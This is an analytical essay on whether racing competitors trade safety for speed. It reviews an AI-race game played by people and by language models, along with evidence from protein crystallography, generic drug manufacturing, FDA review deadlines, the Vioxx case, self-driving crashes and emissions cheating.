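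The response to the rival is the stronger finding. It is highly significant in the first two columns, and the coefficient is even larger, at 0.863, in a simpler version of the analysis. But the coefficient falls by more than half in the last column, which uses the type of model the researchers had preregistered for testing attitudes to risk. Some pairs seem to have settled into a habit of unsafe play, and once the analysis allows for that, the move in a single round explains less.

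The effect of falling behind is much less robust, even though it gives the paper its title. It only just reaches significance in one column, and it applies only when both players made a safe move in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect in the other cases. If only the rival had been unsafe, each step of lead changes the log-odds of an unsafe move by −0.08. If the player had been unsafe, the change is about +0.2, so players who were further ahead were more likely to make another unsafe move. In the simpler analysis, which uses one coefficient for all these cases, that coefficient is also slightly positive.

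Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who like taking risks will often be leading because of risks they have already taken. This can hide any tendency of trailing players to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their coefficients describe associations and don't isolate the effect of one round's move on the next.

### What a race without a control group leaves open

Every player in this experiment had exactly one rival and played under the same rules. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone or had less incentive to win, the experiment can't show how much competition contributed to the 58% of moves that were unsafe. Rivalry added 38 percentage points if solitary developers would have chosen the unsafe move 20% of the time, but nothing if they would have chosen it 58% of the time for the extra points. Fernández Domingos and Han list the fixed level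 of competition among the study's limitations, yet they also conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it because it never varied that pressure.

A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who had it, whereas most of the models of AI races assume that a disaster ruins every firm. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would take fewer risks or more if others could be harmed.

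Another problem is that only winners face a setback. A player who is certain to lose does best by making an unsafe move every time, because it pays more and can't lead to a setback. Any extra risk-taking by players who were far behind could therefore come from this rule rather than from a fear of losing. Real companies that lose a race can still sell a dangerous product.

Finally, the players were individuals who spent about 20 minutes on a task for a few pounds. A company has lawyers, engineers who may object and a reputation that outlasts one race, but it also has far more to gain from winning. It's therefore unclear whether the experiment exaggerates or understates what firms would do.

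### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. The study involved no new human players, but the team recalculated the main human coefficients from the published data and got almost identical values.

In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe moves across the seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose the unsafe move 56% of the time in those rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%.

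Similar averages can come from very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was high. People behaved almost the same in each version. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. It barely predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, which varied more with its position in the race.

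Each model also used a narrower range of strategies than people did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them.

Probably not all such models understand the game. Another model tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the story around the game altered its choices when the letter P stood for the safe move, but not when Q did. Because its behaviour depended on details that don't affect the payoffs, a model of this kind is a poor substitute for an executive, or even for a volunteer on Prolific.

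The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the OpenAI models.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Adding companies had no steady effect. GPT-5.4-nano was more reckless in three-company races (84%) than in two-company races (54%), but GPT-5-nano showed no such jump. The larger races also had no matching two-company version, and adding companies changed the points at stake in each round. When every company plays safe, each gains 1 point a round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 points in a five-company race. Pham and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as an effect of group size, and each figure comes from only 30 races.

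### Experiments that changed the number of rivals

Older experiments with people did vary the competition, but they tested gambling rather than product safety. In one of the clearest, *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 Norwegian students played a game in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Each student started a round with 100 points and could bet any number of them in a lottery. In most versions, the lottery had a 20% chance of returning four times the bet and otherwise returned nothing. The student with the most points at the end of the round won cash, and the others got nothing.

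With four players, someone who bets less than everyone else wins whenever the other three all lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time. Betting more than the others wins much less often. Yet most students bet, and they bet more when the game was more competitive:

| Version | Average bet out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 |
| Four players | 36.7 |
| Four players, who learn the winner's total each round | 50.5 |

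The researchers halved the prize in the two-player version to keep expected earnings the same, so they could attribute the difference to competition with more confidence than Fernández Domingos and Han could. The students also bet more after a round in which the winner had a high total. Those totals were misleading, since a very high one could only come from a lucky bet.

The result suggests that competition can make people take risks that don't help them win, which none of the models of calculating firms would predict. It may also partly reflect confusion, since more students found the best strategy over the 15 rounds. The size of the effect also depends on the contest. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, compared contests with two and eight players and varied how much a small difference in performance affected the chance of winning. Risk-taking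 rose most in eight-player contests where small differences mattered a lot.

Biathlon is a closer parallel to rushing a product, because athletes who ski faster just before they shoot tend to miss more targets. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) found that professionals skied faster just before shooting when they had more competitors close by. The study didn't assign rivals at random, but the researchers also surveyed the athletes' attitudes to risk and found that these didn't explain the pattern.

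### Do those who trail take more risks?

People who are behind often take more risks, particularly when they still have a realistic chance of catching up. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at major championships. Lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, and heavier weights are riskier. Those in sixth place chose weights about 1.8 kg heavier than those in first, after the researchers adjusted for differences between athletes. Further down the ranking, lifters took less risk, and those below 17th place took no more than the leader.

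In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) ran a two-person laboratory tournament and found that risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. The link between the gambles matters because a trailing player gains nothing from one that succeeds only when the leader's does too.

Some studies have not found that competitors take more risk when they are behind. A 2003 study by Taylor, cited in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), found that leading mutual fund managers took more risk and trailing managers took less. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a natural experiment and found no support for the prediction that those behind would take more risk at the end.

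Both rank and pay seem to affect how much risk people take. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk even when only their rank was at stake, whereas underperforming students did so only when competing for money. In another set of experiments, *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry* (2018), the same researchers had 965 professionals invest on behalf of other people. Those who fell behind took more risk with their clients' money, but not when they received a flat fee.

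## Does racing to be first lower quality in drug research and drug making?

Drug research consists of many separate races, so economists can compare those with many competitors to those with almost none. The clearest comparison comes from the laboratory, where scientists who fear a rival seem to work faster and less accurately. The evidence that racing lowers quality is weaker for the medicines patients take, partly because the law requires trials before a new drug goes on sale.

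### The race to publish a protein

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Drugs typically work by binding to a protein, so knowing its shape can help chemists design one. To find the shape, a biologist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and adjusts a computer model until it fits the resulting pattern. Spending extra months on the crystals or the model can make the result more accurate, but it also gives a rival time to publish first.

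Most journals require biologists to deposit protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure released for each. The archive calculates or checks several quality scores by computer, so scientists can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientist set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles.

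They couldn't observe how much competition each scientist expected, so they estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. Starting with more than 4,000 variables, such as the species, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein, they predicted how the paper reporting its structure would rank for citations in its first three years. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation, but proteins with a higher predicted rank did tend to have more competition. The chance that two teams had both deposited a structure before either became public was about 6% for a protein at the 10th percentile of predicted rank and about 10% for one at the 90th.

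Scientists finished the structures of high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower in quality. On a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to the edge of the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the protein reduces the quality gap by only about 10%, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less to lose if someone else published first. The published coefficients give these changes between a low-potential and a high-potential protein:

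| | Other scientists | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

If important proteins are harder for both groups to the same degree, the last column shows the effect of rivalry. The column would understate that effect if the structural genomics groups also worried somewhat about rivals. However, those groups didn't work on a random selection of proteins, since theirs were smaller and less studied on average.

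Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Some were told that a rival team was very unlikely, and others that one was very likely. The first group expected to take 17 months and the second expected to take 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, with a score 3.4% lower. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers. The staged AI race lacked this kind of comparison between people who expected a rival and people who didn't. However, people may not do what they say they would, and only about a tenth of the structural biologists invited completed the survey. The small drop in checks suggests that much of the time saved would come from something else, perhaps working harder or putting other projects aside.

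The results are less clear for races that actually happened. Scientists finished the structures in these races about five months sooner than others, but the quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that races identified afterwards are a poor measure of that fear. This is plausible, but a poor measure should have obscured the effect on speed too. Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins attract more races. Scientists finished the human protein structures about two months sooner, at a quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. That result reflects rivalry only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

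Even with these problems, this is the cleanest evidence that racing lowers quality, because it covers thousands of similar projects, the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, and some of the scientists had much less reason to race.

The study is about academic quality, though, not patient safety. An inaccurate protein structure doesn't itself harm patients, and a drug based on it would still have to pass trials. The harm is mostly wasted time and money. By one rule of thumb, about 35% of the structures from the more competitive scientists were too coarse for designing drugs. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually meant starting again with new crystals.

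Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost a total of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The low figure is based on 18,963 repeated structures at $80,000 each, and the high one on 54,816 at $160,000 each. They attribute all the repeats in both estimates to racing, though biologists would presumably have redone some structures anyway as their equipment improved.

The field once had an informal way to prevent this. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it to solve the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

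### Competing to make the same drug

Manufacturing affects patients more directly, but manufacturers usually compete to have the lowest price, not to be first. Since 1984, US law has let companies sell a generic copy of a drug without repeating the original trials if they show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the copy is equivalent. They can't change the drug's design, but they have a lot of freedom in how they train workers, maintain machines and choose suppliers.

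*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) used the FDA's list of approved drugs to measure how much competition each product faced, and compared this with recalls for manufacturing faults. The sample covered 939 recalls at 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018).

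Ball and colleagues separated the recalls by how much choice managers had. Managers have little choice but to recall a drug if a fault could kill someone or cause an injury that needs treatment, but they can more easily decide against a recall if the fault is a small mistake on a label. More competition was associated with more recalls for serious faults and fewer for minor ones.

The researchers argue that firms under price pressure relax their factory standards and that their managers also overlook small faults. Fewer minor recalls probably don't mean fewer minor faults, because it would be odd for competition to reduce small mistakes while increasing dangerous ones. Managers can let small faults pass because companies issue nearly all recalls of medical products voluntarily, as Ball explained in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*.

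The study shows an association but does not establish a cause, because drugs with many manufacturers may differ from drugs with few in other ways that affect recalls, such as how many people take them or how hard they are to make. The result is consistent with corner-cutting, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups of biologists.

### Quality that buyers can't see

Ball's (2025) testimony to a US Senate committee, *Prescription for Trouble*, explains why generics might be especially vulnerable. Better manufacturing costs more, but patients, pharmacists and insurers can't tell a well-made generic from a badly made one. A careful manufacturer therefore can't easily charge extra, and a careless one can undercut it.

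Ball and co-authors looked for signs of harm by matching generics with the same active ingredient, form and route into the body. Among the 2,443 drugs they studied, according to ScienceAlert, those made in India had 54% more reports of serious events, such as hospitalisation or death, than those made in the United States. The difference was mainly among older generics. In IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher*, co-author John Gray noted that older drugs keep getting cheaper and competition to hold down costs gets more intense.

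That explanation is reasonable, but the study compared countries, not levels of competition, and oversight also differed between them. The FDA traditionally gave Indian plants weeks or months of notice before an inspection, while it gave American plants little or none. When it tried unannounced inspections in India, the odds of a plant getting the worst result rose by nearly 250%, according to Ball. That increase would turn a 10% chance into about 28%. Both price pressure and weak inspection may contribute, since the first gives manufacturers a reason to cut corners and the second makes them less likely to be caught.

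In *Poisoned Pills*, Clark-Joseph (2026) told the same committee about a project that independently tested 25 drugs from 359 suppliers. It rated 72% of the suppliers "green" for quality and 15% "red", and found no correlation between price and quality. Clark-Joseph co-founded Valisure, the laboratory that does this testing, which stands to gain if buyers demand more of it.

Price and quality weren't correlated, as they should have been if low prices alone caused bad quality. This is what one would expect if buyers can't see quality and so don't pay for it, because good and bad manufacturers then sell at much the same price. In a medical journal article attached to Clark-Joseph's testimony, the physicians Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann argue that price competition first moved production to countries with cheap labour and lax regulation, then led some manufacturers to compromise on quality.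 They add that most generics are safe. Price competition may well make a minority of manufacturers careless, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes the typical generic dangerous.

### When the regulator is in a hurry

Researchers have also studied time pressure on the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the agency, which in return aims to decide on most applications by a deadline. For most new drugs, the deadline was at first 12 months and later 10. Drugs that promise a major improvement have a 6-month deadline. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

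*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Among drugs with a six-month deadline that were still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

The study then examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline, the odds of later needing a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high.

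These ratios depend on a small number of drugs with safety problems. Carpenter had published a similar analysis in 2008 and corrected it after the FDA found errors. In the corrected version, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had serious safety problems, against 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. That is roughly 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few would change the ratio noticeably. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said many were missing from the FDA's own records too.

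In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in the 2012 study's data and allowed for other explanations. They found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. The effect of the deadlines is best treated as unsettled.

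Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right that hurried reviews miss more dangers, the argument about racing also needs evidence that rivals cause companies to hurry. Their study doesn't measure competition, because the FDA has no rival that might approve the drug first, and its deadline is the same whether one company or ten are working on similar treatments. The deadlines also got useful drugs to waiting patients sooner, a benefit that a count of safety problems leaves out.

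### Vioxx and Celebrex

The painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex appear to be an example of a dangerous race. Both belonged to a new class of drugs intended to treat arthritis with fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers. The FDA approved Celebrex, from Searle and its marketing partner Pfizer, at the end of 1998. It approved Merck's Vioxx less than five months later, after a six-month priority review. In September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide because a trial had shown that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

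Internal documents that emerged from lawsuits show that Merck was thinking about its rival. In one, Merck described the purpose of an early trial, ADVANTAGE, as speeding up the use of Vioxx, the second drug in a highly competitive new class. The trial gave doctors experience with Vioxx around the time of its launch. This is good evidence that rivalry affected how Merck marketed the drug, but not that it made Merck spend less on safety.

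A slide prepared for Merck executives in 2000 bears more directly on safety. The executives were considering a trial to measure the risk to the heart, and the slide listed several arguments against it, including that there was no compelling marketing need and that the results would not arrive during the "critical period". A company worried about Celebrex might reason this way, but so might any company that didn't want bad news about a new product.

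The most serious dispute concerned VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The results published in a leading medical journal in November 2000 included 17 heart attacks among people taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen, but left out three more in the Vioxx group. In December 2005, after lawsuits had produced evidence that someone deleted heart data from the manuscript two days before submission, the journal published a formal expression of concern. The researchers said that the three heart attacks happened after a preset cut-off date, and they declined to correct the paper.

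Merck had reasons unrelated to competition from Celebrex to play down Vioxx's heart risk. Vioxx was earning about $2.5 billion a year by 2003, and patents on several of the company's other big sellers had expired or soon would. Merck would have wanted to protect those sales even without a competitor. Its scientists also argued, and some probably believed, that naproxen might protect the heart, which would explain the difference in VIGOR even if Vioxx did no harm.

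The makers of Celebrex also presented their results selectively, publishing only the first six months of their main safety trial. The trial had run for longer, and the drug's advantage for the stomach looked weaker in the full results. But Celebrex, which reached the market first, is still on sale. A large trial published in 2016 found that, at moderate doses, it was no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

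Competition may have helped to expose the danger of Vioxx. Merck ran the VIGOR trial to prove that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, a claim that would have helped it sell against both Celebrex and older painkillers. The same trial produced the first strong warning about heart attacks. The case shows that commercial motives can distort how a company studies and reports a risk. But these documents don't show that Merck would have been more careful without Celebrex, so they don't establish that the race in particular was to blame.

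### What compulsory trials prevent

A company normally can't sell a new drug in the United States until trials have shown that it is safe and effective enough for the FDA. Its rivals face the same requirement, so a careful company needn't fear that a competitor will skip the trials. In the two-firm game, a rule like this would make both firms choose the careful option, and each firm's expected payoff would be 50 instead of 40. Companies have sometimes added their own promises. In 2020, for example, nine vaccine makers pledged to finish large trials before seeking approval. Drug makers have also done some work jointly under antitrust clearance.

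But a company still decides much about its trials, including which patients to enrol, how long to follow them and which drug to compare with its own. It can save time on any of these within limits the regulator accepts. None of the studies discussed here measures whether companies with close rivals run shorter or smaller trials than they otherwise would.

Rushing can also cause mistakes within a trial. In 2020 AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers in its COVID-19 vaccine trial half the intended dose. Hill and Stein think the likely cause was extreme time pressure. Much of that pressure came from the pandemic, though, so it's hard to say how much rivalry contributed.

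Trials also miss some dangers however carefully a company runs them. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. Among a million later users, there would be about 100 cases. Other harms are hard to detect because they take a long time to appear. About 5,000 people took Vioxx in trials before its approval without a clear increase in heart attacks. In the trial that ended its sale, the added risk appeared only after 18 months of use.

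The protection is weakest in generic manufacturing. A generic company has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, but it doesn't run large safety trials, and approval can't guarantee the quality of every later batch. Patients depend on the company's own checks and on inspectors to catch bad batches. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FDA had not inspected 61% of foreign drug plants in the previous five years.

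## Did competition push carmakers to release unsafe software?

Unlike drug companies, US carmakers certify their own products. When Uber was testing self-driving cars in Arizona in 2018, no federal standard covered automated driving, and companies could choose whether to send the regulator a safety report. This gave them more room to cut corners than drug companies have. Investigators have documented serious failures at Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Volkswagen, but seldom examined whether competition contributed to them. Evidence about motive comes largely from emails, lawsuits and employees. The strongest statistical evidence comes from the garages that test cars' exhaust emissions.

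### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

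| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before acting |
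| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it never identified her as crossing the road. It also had no setting for pedestrians intending to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing that. The one-second pause was meant to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car slowed gently and the operator had to intervene.

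Uber disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The technical problem was real, but Uber solved it within nine months of the crash, once it had a strong enough reason. By December 2018 it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which commands should take priority.

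The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also held Uber partly responsible. People are very bad at staying attentive to a machine that rarely fails, and Uber did little to keep its operators alert. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

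Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. It also had warning signs, since its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor, while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

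Uber's decision to cut its test-car crews from two people to one looks particularly like a trade of safety for speed. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording easier, and that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. With one operator per car, the same staff can do twice as many hours of testing. After the crash, Uber went back to two.

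### Was Uber racing Waymo?

The NTSB blamed these failures on an inadequate safety culture, which a company can have with or without competitors. Other sources provide plenty of evidence of rivalry. Uber's main competitor was Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Fortune (2016) quoted Uber's head of product, Jeff Holden, as saying that the technology would not be evenly distributed. Holden thought Uber might not have to be the very first but would suffer if it was late.

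Waymo later sued Uber for stealing trade secrets, and the trial made much blunter messages public. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google for Uber, wrote to Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about a strategy to "take all the shortcuts we can". He said Uber was in a race it needed to win, Hawkins recounted in *The Waymo v. Uber trial has shaken my confidence in self-driving cars*.

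These messages come as close as anything in the public record to an admission of corner-cutting. But a shortcut can mean hiring a rival's engineers or buying a start-up, and the lawsuit was about trade secrets, not safety. Also, Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 and Kalanick resigned in June, months before the company took the second operator out of its cars. Their attitudes may have persisted at Uber, but the messages don't show why their successors made that decision.

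Uber was also a long way behind. In March 2018 its cars could travel about 13 miles before a person had to intervene, compared with nearly 5,600 for Waymo's, according to a New York Times investigation that Cheddar discussed with the Times reporter. Differences in test roads and in how companies count interventions can hardly explain a 400-fold gap. By Dafoe's definition, a firm so far behind is under little competitive pressure. But if Holden was right that Uber only had to avoid being late, it still had a lot to gain by catching up.

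Insiders gave Business Insider a different explanation. They alleged that in the months before the crash, the unit's leaders were preoccupied with giving the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth demonstration ride. Braking hard at every false alarm would make the ride uncomfortable. If that is why the engineers restricted the braking, the immediate pressure came from inside Uber and could have arisen at a company with no competitors.

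Competition probably explains why Uber wanted to test so many miles so quickly. It's much less clear that competition explains the missing safety division or the disabled brakes, because a monopolist might have neglected safety in the same ways.

### Cruise and the pressure to expand

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was a much closer rival to Waymo than Uber had been. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car driven by a human there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The Cruise car's software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

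Cruise showed regulators a video the next day but did not tell them about the dragging, which many of its employees already knew about. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise behaved after the crash. In its January 2024 report, the firm blamed that behaviour on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. A separate engineering review explained the software's mistake. Given the law firm's task, its report is strong evidence about how candid Cruise was, but weak evidence about whether the company had expanded too quickly before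 the crash.

The evidence for that comes mainly from people who worked at Cruise. Insiders told reporters in November 2023 that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed ahead of safety and wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. General Motors had also told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025. Both suggest pressure to grow, but the revenue target would have existed without Waymo. Former employees of a company in crisis may also want to blame the boss. Still, a close rival probably mattered more at Cruise than in the other two self-driving cases, because Cruise and Waymo were competing for the same passengers on the same streets and Cruise was announcing new cities in quick succession.

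### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's software differs in that a human driver has to supervise it. The company sold a basic version called Autopilot and a more capable one called Full Self-Driving, both of which can steer, brake and accelerate. The danger is that drivers will trust them too much. The NTSB named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two Tesla crashes, a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 and another crash in California in 2018.

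In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 360,000 cars because Full Self-Driving could break traffic laws at junctions, and that December it recalled about 2 million because Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla carried out both recalls by updating the cars' software remotely. The federal regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the second update had worked. In October 2025 it opened another inquiry into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, covering nearly 2.9 million cars.

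In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami also found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed a young woman after a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. A California administrative judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Tesla avoided having its California sales licence suspended by changing its marketing early in 2026.

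Neither the recalls nor the verdict depended on whether Tesla was worried about competitors. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot and being worth basically nothing. A financial incentive that large would tempt a company to hurry even if no other company were working on self-driving.

Tesla's competitors also made different choices. When General Motors introduced Super Cruise in 2017, the system used a camera to check whether drivers were watching the road and was allowed only on highways the company had mapped. If competition alone had forced carmakers to relax such limits, General Motors would have relaxed them too, so Tesla's approach reflected at least partly its own strategy.

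### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen knew what its software did. The software in its diesel cars used sensor readings such as speed, steering angle and air pressure to recognise a laboratory test, in which the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

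Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. According to the facts it agreed to in court, supervisors realised in 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emissions limits and attract enough customers, so they chose to cheat on the limits. When some engineers objected, a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught.

This looks more like an effect of competition than anything in the Tesla case does. Buyers could choose another brand, and the pollution controls made the cars less attractive. For example, one cleaner technology needed a tank of fluid that took up boot space. But a monopolist would also have had to persuade Americans to buy diesel instead of petrol, so the agreed facts don't isolate the effect of rival carmakers. Rivalry also doesn't always make cars dirtier. Three German carmakers, including Volkswagen, cooperated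 to limit a pollution control when they agreed to keep those tanks small.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of emissions cheating among carmakers more generally. The researchers combined data on cars' actual emissions with two measures of competition: the carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. Fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. This makes competition a more plausible part of the explanation for Volkswagen's cheating, but it can't show what the company would have done with fewer competitors.

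### Twenty-eight million emissions tests

Emissions inspections make it easier to estimate the effect of competition, because thousands of garages do the same job under the same rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Each facility had an average of 1.6 others within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

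Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so the increase amounts to roughly one in 80 of the cars that failed. If no facility had had a rival within 0.2 miles, cars would have failed about 39,000 more tests over the four years.

More garages might attract better-maintained cars, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Modern cars store a fault code when something goes wrong with the emissions system. A mechanic can erase the codes just before a test, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the car has been driven far enough since the reset to check itself. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one unset, which made the trick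 harder. If garages in areas with many competitors were cheating this way, competition should have a larger effect on the older cars.

The published coefficients give these changes in the pass rate for each additional rival:

| Group | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Model years 2001 and later | 0.00 |
| Facilities open more than a year | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |
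| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 |

The first two rows are the most convincing. It's hard to see why better maintenance would raise the pass rate only for models whose tests were easier to cheat. The other rows fit the same explanation. New garages have few loyal customers and need to win some, while owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages. The figure for luxury cars is not statistically different from zero.

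Another check, on facilities that test only their own vehicles, gave a less clear result. These facilities, such as those belonging to police departments and universities, have no customers to lose, so the number of garages nearby shouldn't affect their pass rate if rivalry explains the main result. But their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each additional garage nearby. Bennett and colleagues treat this as support for their explanation, because leniency didn't rise where there was no competition. However, no change would have been stronger support, because the fall suggests that areas with more garages differ in some way the researchers didn't measure. They acknowledge that they can't definitively call the relationship causal, since garages choose where to open.

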